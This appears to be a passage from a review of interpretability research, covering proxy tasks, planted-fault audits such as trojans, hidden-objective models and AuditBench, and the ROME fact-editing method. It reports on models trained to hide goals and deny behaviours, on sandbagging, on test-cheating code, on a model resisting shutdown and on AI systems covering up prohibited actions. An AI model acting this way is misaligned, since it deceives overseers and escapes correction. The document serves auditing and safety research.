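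The shop should use the sentence, even though the engineer has found something true about the model. The engineer should also test the two repairs together, because the direction might still be worth using if the combination lowered the rate to, say, 2%. The result could also change if customers learned to talk the model out of its instructions, and a fair comparison would then have to include customers who try.

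The two mechanistic criteria overlap, because both require unrelated behaviour to stay the same. A repair with large side effects would fail both, so counting how many criteria a repair passes is a poor way to score it. The criteria also don't specify how much damage is acceptable. A one-point drop in accuracy that a shop could tolerate may be serious for a hospital.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods first

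Orgad and colleagues describe how to judge finished research, while Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and their colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned with choosing what to work on. Their team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately a small number of active features could reproduce a model's activations. The error shrank, but nobody could say how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from testing its prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false.

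Some researchers start from a "North Star", a distant goal that would help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One such goal might be to find evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. Researchers can rarely measure progress towards the North Star directly, because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that gives an objective result on today's models. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether another group, which doesn't know the goal, can discover it. A proxy task is suitable only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

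If a team thinks it understands why a model behaves in some way, a proxy task can also be to predict what the model will do in a new situation and then check. This answers the complaint that proxy tasks reward only engineering tricks.

Once they have a task, the researchers first try the simplest methods that might work: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, writing the beginning of its answer for it, training a probe, or steering. They turn to more complicated methods if these fail. Google DeepMind's team used the first two to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, and stopped there because they had their answer. The team says it would still welcome a highly complex method that demonstrably worked, including one that came from ambitious reverse-engineering.

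Some projects begin with curiosity instead of a task. For these, the team advises setting a time limit in advance, and aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When time runs out, the researchers look for a proxy task on which their discovery makes a difference, and may choose the task to suit the discovery. If they find none, they may extend the limit once. The team also recommends starting in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, which rules out very small models such as GPT-2 small unless there is a particularly convincing reason.

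### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction a year later. For most of its history, the team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

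One reason Lindsey gives is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more problems, which makes developing monitors that read activations more urgent.

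Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. The team has put substantial effort into investigating these incidents, which requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which circumstances influenced its decision. The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models (whether they behave as their developers intend).

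The decline of models' written reasoning complicates Google DeepMind's advice. Reading that reasoning is among the easiest methods on its list, and it worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the easy methods will fail more often, and researchers will need to examine the model's internals sooner. They can still try the methods in the same order, but a method that was needlessly complicated in 2025 may be necessary now.

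One such method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward readable or true descriptions. AI agents equipped with the method still outperformed baselines on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

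This technique is far more elaborate than a probe, and it trains on reconstruction error, the same kind of measure from which Google DeepMind's team had learned so little about SAEs. Reconstruction error can evidently be a reasonable training objective, but it is a mistake to treat it as the measure of success, so the auditing benchmark matters more here than the quality of the reconstruction.

Neither company has given up basic research. Anthropic's team still studies how models think and generalise, and is developing ways to describe this at different levels of abstraction. Ten days before the update, Shone and Dunlap published their work on neurons, done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Besides the results on neurons with unrelated functions, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

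The teams also differ in how they use tasks. According to Google DeepMind's essay, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. His group starts with an interesting question and tries many things until it understands what is going on. The DeepMind researchers regard the group as unusually successful at this, but expect that most researchers would do better with stricter limits. They may be right, although a few successful projects by one experienced team can't show how the same freedom would work for others.

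These changes of direction are evidence of which approaches two well-informed teams expect to produce useful results. They are weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, because both teams were also responding to rapid progress in AI and to urgent safety problems. A company that has to explain an incident this month will prefer a partial answer now to a complete one in ten years, even if it believes the complete one is attainable.

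### Can anyone choose discoveries by their expected use?

David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, published *In Defense of Curiosity* a few days after Google DeepMind's essay. In Orgad and colleagues' summary, he argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to actionable insights, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, replied to Google DeepMind with the stronger claim that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to make such a prediction before they had their theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

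Interpretability has at least one good example of research that aimed to understand models and proved useful for designing them. Researchers studying how small language models work found induction heads, which appeared in the indirect-object circuit and help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. According to Orgad and colleagues, the discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model whose predecessors had no such mechanism. A team trying to design a new architecture might not have thought to look inside small language models.

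But people remember Newton, Darwin and induction heads because they succeeded. To compare curiosity with planning, one would also have to count the projects driven by curiosity that led nowhere, and nobody has a list of those. A 2024 study that Orgad and colleagues cite is a partial substitute. It found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and seldom as the reason for a change in training, architecture or evaluation. This suggests that few of these papers have led to practical results so far, though some of their ideas may still become useful later, as Bau and Ngo expect.

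If nobody can predict which projects will succeed, it is a bad idea to demand a practical use before a project starts, but researchers can still test a discovery once they have made it. Google DeepMind's advice for exploratory projects requires only a test at that later stage, since researchers may pick the task after they see the result. Orgad and colleagues likewise ask the field to track usefulness without requiring it of every study.

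The main disagreement is over how long to wait for results. A two-week check works only if good research directions show some promise early, and a deep theory may not. The Google DeepMind team accepts that research on new architectures needs longer, and its members say they disagree about how much undirected work there should be. They argue for less of it on the grounds that researchers already do too much because they enjoy it. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much would be right. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have good reason to prefer results that arrive in time, while those who expect it to take decades can take on more projects that may fail.

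Ngo's deeper worry is that researchers who look for small, reliable improvements have stopped trying to solve alignment. He later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of AI safety, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than those. One reply was that most progress comes from such improvements, and another was that they could greatly reduce the risk even if nothing "solves" the problem. Which side is right depends on whether many partial safeguards would be enough against a very capable AI system, which interpretability experiments on current models can't settle.

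### Was reverse-engineering a mistake from the start?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, drew a harsher conclusion from Google DeepMind's change of course, calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of the 2021 research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He thinks the approach dominated for years partly because the community deferred too much to a few admired researchers.

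Google DeepMind's team considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach and attributes the field's practical successes to highly incomplete understanding. One reason to doubt that anyone will achieve near-complete reverse-engineering is that a network with hundreds of billions of weights may have no complete explanation short enough for a person to follow. Another is that larger Gemma 3 models need more active neurons for each token.

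An unattainable goal can still be worth pursuing if the attempt yields useful things. Google DeepMind's team still finds SAEs valuable for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for, though not when researchers already know what they want to study. To show that the whole effort was a mistake, Hendrycks would have to compare these by-products with what the same people could have achieved by working on something else. The team says it made tactical errors and could have progressed much faster, but it blames how it measured progress, which is a different fault from having the wrong goal.

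Cammarata explains the disappointments differently. He says researchers switched from studying a network's own neurons to SAEs only because they had misread a few early examples. If he is right, the poor results of SAEs are evidence against the switch to SAEs but not against the original goal.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against sceptics elsewhere, objects that the essay makes the underlying problems no easier, which is a strong objection to its usefulness. Cammarata's figures measure how legible neurons are, so to answer Hendrycks, someone would still have to use legible neurons to beat a baseline on a practical task.

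Orgad and colleagues defend interpretability research on the grounds that the field is young and its objects of study have existed in their current form for only about five years. That is a reason not to dismiss the field, but a field that was going to fail could be just as young. They concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence of outperforming the alternatives, which is the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

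### How a proxy task can mislead

Research that depends on proxy tasks is also open to an objection from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimising it. Google DeepMind researchers raise this danger themselves, with the example of a lie detector that only works when a model openly writes that it ought to lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every lie told without one.

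Optimising a proxy can go wrong for two reasons, and they need different remedies. One is luck. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a lie detector, each of which is really right 80% of the time and makes its errors independently. The team tests every version on 200 statements. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points,

and the best of 50 scores will lie about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, at roughly 86%. If the team picks that version and reports its score, it will overstate the detector's accuracy by six points. A fresh set of 200 statements will reveal this, because the score will probably fall back to around 80%.

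If every lie in a benchmark comes with an open admission, testing on new statements of the same kind will confirm the high score without exposing the problem. The team has to notice what the statements have in common and collect lies without admissions. This is why Google DeepMind's researchers advise others to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, and to replace a task once it no longer tracks the North Star.

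Measures of understanding are proxies too, so abandoning proxy tasks would not remove the problem. Researchers worked to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when it was unclear how that error related to any use. The method that led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark got part of its score from circuits that didn't match the model. With a practical task, people outside the field can at least tell whether the result is good or bad.

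The warning is most serious when nobody can check the proxy against the real goal. The shop in the invented example can count refunds, but a team that wants to detect deception in future models has no such count and often has to practise on models deliberately made deceptive. Google DeepMind's researchers are wary of these artificial models, whose quirks may not appear in real ones, and ask for a particularly convincing case before anyone relies on them. Yet they also recommend the exercise with the hidden goal, which uses such a model, because the people who planted the goal can tell whether the others have found it.

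## Finding a fault that was planted in a model

People who plant a fault in a model know what an investigator should find, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. A planted-fault test usually has four steps.

1. The organisers train a defect into a model. They check that it appears when it should, for instance whenever a photograph contains a certain sticker, and rarely otherwise.
2. They hand the model to investigators who don't know what the defect is. Some of the investigators also get the interpretability method under test.
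3. Each investigator describes the defect or picks it from a list.
4. The organisers compare the success rates with and without the method. The difference is the method's uplift.

If 60% of investigators find the fault with a method and 50% find it without the method, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Investigators get no credit for a persuasive explanation of the wrong thing, so the score doesn't depend on whether people like the explanation.

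A planted fault could still be easier or harder to find than a natural one. It may be easier because organisers often train intensively on one narrow behaviour, which can leave stronger traces in the model than ordinary training would, and because investigators know there is something to find. But organisers may also make the fault harder to find by training the model to deny it, or by accidentally damaging the model's ability to hold a conversation, which removes an easy way to investigate it.

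### Faults in data, weights and test images

The early experiments used image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the model's weights and the test images, then checked whether attribution maps revealed each fault.

To plant one fault in the data, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier could tell pictures of empty sky from pictures of empty forest 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Against a more lenient standard, each method's own map of the empty background, all of them scored at least 0.78. VarGrad, which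 measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added, scored 0.98 on the lenient standard and 0.08 on the strict one. The conclusion that maps reveal a false background is reasonable, but a single score can hide large differences between methods.

Maps did not reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from two classifiers, one that had learned the wrong label and one that had learned the right one. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer would see little difference.

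They planted a fault in the weights by replacing trained weights with random numbers, as in their earlier sanity checks, and found that several relatives of Guided Backprop also ignored the change. To plant a fault in the test images, they gave pictures of clothing to a classifier trained only on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked fairly similar to those of a classifier trained on clothing, with a similarity score of 0.70, but the two rankings of pixels by importance were essentially uncorrelated. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss that the classifier had been given the wrong kind of image.

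Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. With two kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a healthy classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds, while with Integrated Gradients it was 3 for both. Testers rejected classifiers with the other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Maps would be most useful when the predictions look right, but in that case the testers were unsure.

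### A false cue that nobody suspects

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on the background knows what to look for in a map. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested the harder case where the engineer has no suspicion. The researchers added one of three cues to the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

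To confirm that a classifier *f* relied on a cue, they took images that it didn't already assign to the cue's class *j*, added the cue, and measured

P( *f*(image with cue) = *j* | *f*(image without cue) ≠ *j* ).

A classifier counted as faulty if this probability was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The table gives similarity scores for a classifier that estimated age from hand X-rays and had learned to associate the hospital tag with children before puberty.

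| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal classifiers on an X-ray without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Normal classifier on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The top row covers the case where an engineer thinks to try a tagged X-ray, and the maps mark the tag. The bottom row weakens that result, because the maps also mark the tag to a considerable extent when the classifier ignores it, so an engineer could blame a tag that has no effect.

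In the middle row, the engineer has only ordinary X-rays. Guided Backprop produced much the same map for both classifiers. The gradient maps differed more, with a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. But engineers seldom have a copy of the classifier without the fault to compare with, and even if they did, they couldn't infer a hospital tag from a difference on untagged X-rays. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

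The strongest evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only one group received a warning about possible false cues. Participants then rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5, as in the earlier study. Without a warning, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad maps and for a method that lists influential training images.

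*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. Both positions can be right, because an explanation may contain a detectable trace of a fault that people overlook.

### Trojans in an image network

An attribution map can reveal a cue only if the engineer has an image that contains it. Feature synthesis doesn't need such an image because it constructs pictures that produce a chosen output. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested feature synthesis on trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger in the input and a wrong output.

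They put 12 trojans into ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, by altering a small fraction of its training images.

- Four triggers were small patches. A smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- Four were visual styles applied to the whole image. The texture of elephant skin always led to "ice cream".
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork anywhere in the photograph led to "cicada", though only 30.8% of the time.

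Casper and colleagues first gave 16 attribution methods an unfair advantage by running them on images that contained a patch. Most still had trouble locating the patch better than an edge detector did.

They then used nine synthesis methods, two of them new, to produce pictures for each trojan. One of the best-performing methods adjusts the internal activations of an image-generating network until the generated picture makes the classifier give the wrong answer when it is pasted into many photographs. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, then looks for real photographs that produce similar activations in the classifier, since people find these easier to recognise.

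For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half of the time on average, and none worked for triggers that were styles. People did best on average when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pictures of neurons deep inside the network were less helpful than pictures of the output neuron for the wrong class, probably because several inner neurons together detect a trigger and many of them also respond to other things.

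A real investigation would be harder in at least two ways. The synthesis methods started from the class that the trojan produced, whereas an engineer with no leads might have to search all 1,000 classes. The engineer would also have to describe the trigger without eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that trojans are usually very strong associations and may be easier to find than real bugs. But they are cautious about dismissing the methods that failed, since the benchmark has only 12 trojans and one question format.

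### A hidden goal and a benchmark of hidden behaviours

Investigators can question a language model as well as examine its activations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. Teams used SAEs, among other techniques, and inspecting which features became active helped them identify the goal (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026).

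This is encouraging evidence that people can uncover a model's hidden goal. But four teams investigating one model can't show how much each technique contributed, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In another 2025 exercise, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so the same search can run thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

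The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. Many of these models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. Some learned only from evasive answers, and others from evasive answers marked as good and confessions marked as bad. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training give 56 models.

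The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could talk to the model under investigation in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had another tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model, 11,648 runs in total. The runs cover only 14 behaviours, so a new set of behaviours could change the ranking of the tools.

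| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

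The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Each uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation.

The benefit of reading a model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained it. For models that had learned from documents and from evasive answers alone, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had also learned from bad examples, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little overall benefit on any group of models.

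The best tool may have succeeded partly because of how the behaviours were planted. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. With this tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on such models, but the tool helped little on models trained on conversations. If a fault arose naturally, the training data would probably not contain 40,000 documents describing it.

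### Useful evidence that an agent fails to use

SAEs did help with some behaviours. One group of models expresses scepticism about specific AI regulations. In a version trained on documents, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation and in 8 with SAEs. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to 14 successes, but prompts that included the start of the model's answer led to 15.

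In other cases, the tools provided good evidence but the agent didn't act on it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They also scored the tools without the agent, by checking whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of the behaviour and whether a model could guess the behaviour from the outputs alone. Tools that did well on these checks didn't always help the agent in a full investigation.

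Sometimes the agent barely used a tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue a text, it never did. In other runs a tool distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The agent also sometimes failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model, for example, cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the specific tests. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

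A stronger agent might close some of this gap. AuditBench scores depend on the tool, the agent and how the evidence is presented, so a poor score doesn't prove that the tool provides no useful information. But it does mean a developer can't assume a new tool will help just because its output looks informative.

### What a model reveals about itself

A tool for reading a model's internals may also appear useful only because the investigators without it asked poor questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this by deciding in advance what a model will reveal. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as buying a car only if it is red and has enough horsepower. Each case has ten attributes, one to four of which determine the answer.

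Some of the models were trained to explain the true rule, others were trained to give a false explanation based on unrelated attributes, and the rest received no training in explanation. An investigating model received ten cases with their answers, and sometimes the output of one tool, and had to predict the answers to 90 more cases.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *D* be the cases already seen, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. If Acc is the best achievable accuracy, then

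0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) ),

where *I* is the information about the answer that the tool supplies beyond everything else. If the model's own words already give the complete rule, *I* is zero and even a perfect tool can't improve the result.

| Information added to the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
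| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The column headings describe how the researchers trained the models. An investigator saw an explanation only in the second row. Asking for an explanation worked best when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, RelP, the modified gradient method that did well on circuits, gave the largest gain. The margins of error are about two percentage points, so the SAEs and circuit tracing made no reliable difference.

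Gradients measure how much each attribute affects the answer, which is what the investigator needs to know. Most of the other tools mainly showed which attributes and values were in the input. A feature for "red" can be active because the car is red, even if colour doesn't affect the model's answer. RelP was much better at identifying the attributes in the rule than its accuracy suggests, but the investigator still had to work out exact thresholds from ten cases. With four attributes in the rule, every method scored between about 57% and 61%, not far above guessing.

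The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigation. It tested 78 variants, but its final version beat RelP by only one or two points. The exact scores are weak evidence about real audits, because the rules were simple, the model was small, and the investigators couldn't choose which cases to see. Still, it is a bad sign that several popular tools failed on such an easy task.

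### The same fault planted in different ways

In AuditBench, the way a behaviour was planted made as much difference as the choice of tool. But some of its models may have shown their behaviour more often than others, which would make them easier to investigate. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

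Four techniques for reading or changing activations gave very different results depending on how the models were trained. No training method always produced the easiest or hardest models to investigate, but models were often harder when the researchers mixed the planted behaviour into a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. Mixing it in is closer to how a natural fault might arise. Models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another faulty model's answers were generally much harder still. A tool that succeeds on the usual kind of planted fault may therefore perform worse on a natural one.

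Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training can also damage a model in ways that make its fault harder to read. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) Some of the Pando models produced nothing when asked to explain a decision, because they had learned to output only "yes" or "no". The team retrained 80 of them with a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely words, improved most on the models that regained the most general knowledge and conversational ability.

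One of their remedies is to move the faulty model's weights part of the way back to the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*(original) + *q* · *W*(faulty).

The faulty model is unchanged at *q* = 1, and the fault is gone at *q* = 0. In one example, the fault appeared about as often at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but at 0.8 the model otherwise behaved more like the original.

Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in an 8-billion-parameter model that answered medical questions. It tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. An agent investigated 163 versions, starting with ten answers that showed the bias. Tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. The agent did best without such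 tools on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to investigate. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge showed more of the bias in their activations. Among models with the gender bias, those that kept more conversational ability showed less of it. These are correlations, so something else about the training may have caused them. For now, a tool needs to work on models trained in several ways before its success is much evidence that it can find faults nobody planted.

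### From planted faults to natural behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that had succeeded in these audits also helped with behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected answers from ordinary models and had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

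Each investigation produced claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims based on the original conversation, with or without a tool. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs and the natural language autoencoders that had helped agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

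None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because they leave something out of place for an investigator to look for. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, that word may show up in its activations during an unrelated conversation. The names "max" and "min", by contrast, were already in the prompt, so their presence in the activations is expected. The investigator needs to know whether they caused the mistake, and the tools almost never showed this. The autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims in which there was one.

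The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting a fault, because the tasks also differ. In an audit, the investigator usually tries to find what is unusual about a model, while in this experiment the predictor had to judge whether a particular edit would change a particular answer. A tool could be good at suggesting possible causes but poor at choosing between them. The researchers also excluded tools that intervene on the model, such as steering and activation patching, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess.

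An engineer can test whether the variable names caused the mistake by changing them. Interpretability tools would be more valuable where no such edit exists, for example when a model may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a warning about these harder ones, where nobody can check the tool's answer.

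## From the location of a fact to an edit of it

An engineer who has located what produces a fault may naturally assume that the location also shows where to change the model. Wrong or outdated facts are a convenient test of this assumption, because anyone can check the model's answer before and after an edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both causal tracing, a method for locating facts, and ROME, a method for rewriting them.

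### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Suppose a model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

1. Run the model on the sentence and save its activations at every layer and token.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, and run the model again. It now has little information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
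3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token replace the activations with the saved ones. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Do this for each layer and token in turn, and record

effect = *P*(Seattle, noise with one restoration) − *P*(Seattle, noise only).

A large effect means the restored activations carry information the model needs for the answer. When researchers trace only the MLPs, they usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

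Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoration helped most at the end of the sentence in the last layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The effect in the last layers is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer. At the subject's last token, restoring a single layer's activations recovered up to 8.7 points, while restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

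"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. It also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact equally well.

### ROME: a rank-one change to one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory. The first half of the MLP produces a list of numbers called a key. Multiplying the key by *W* gives a value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Editing the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome takes three steps.

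1. Find the key, *k*\*. Run the model on "Eiffel Tower" after various short random texts, and average the activations inside the chosen MLP at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value, *v*\*. Search for an MLP output that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while leaving its predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" much as they were.
3. Replace *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) · (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

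*Wk*\* is the value the MLP currently produces for the tower, so *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the required correction. *C* summarises which key activations tend to occur together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse *C*⁻¹ steers the change away from patterns that many keys share. ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that *Ŵk*\* equals *v*\* exactly. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

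The formula also gives the effect on any other key *k*. Its value changes by the same correction multiplied by

*s*(*k*) = (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

This overlap is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and should be close to 0 for everything else. If it were 0.2 for the Louvre, the Louvre would receive a fifth of the tower's correction. The key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the question, so the edit adds nearly the same correction whether the question is about the tower's city, height or architect.

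Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. The scores below are for GPT-2 XL. In the first two columns, an edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. The last column gives the share of similar subjects for which the true answer stays more probable.

| | Edited sentence | Rephrased sentence | Similar subjects |
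|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

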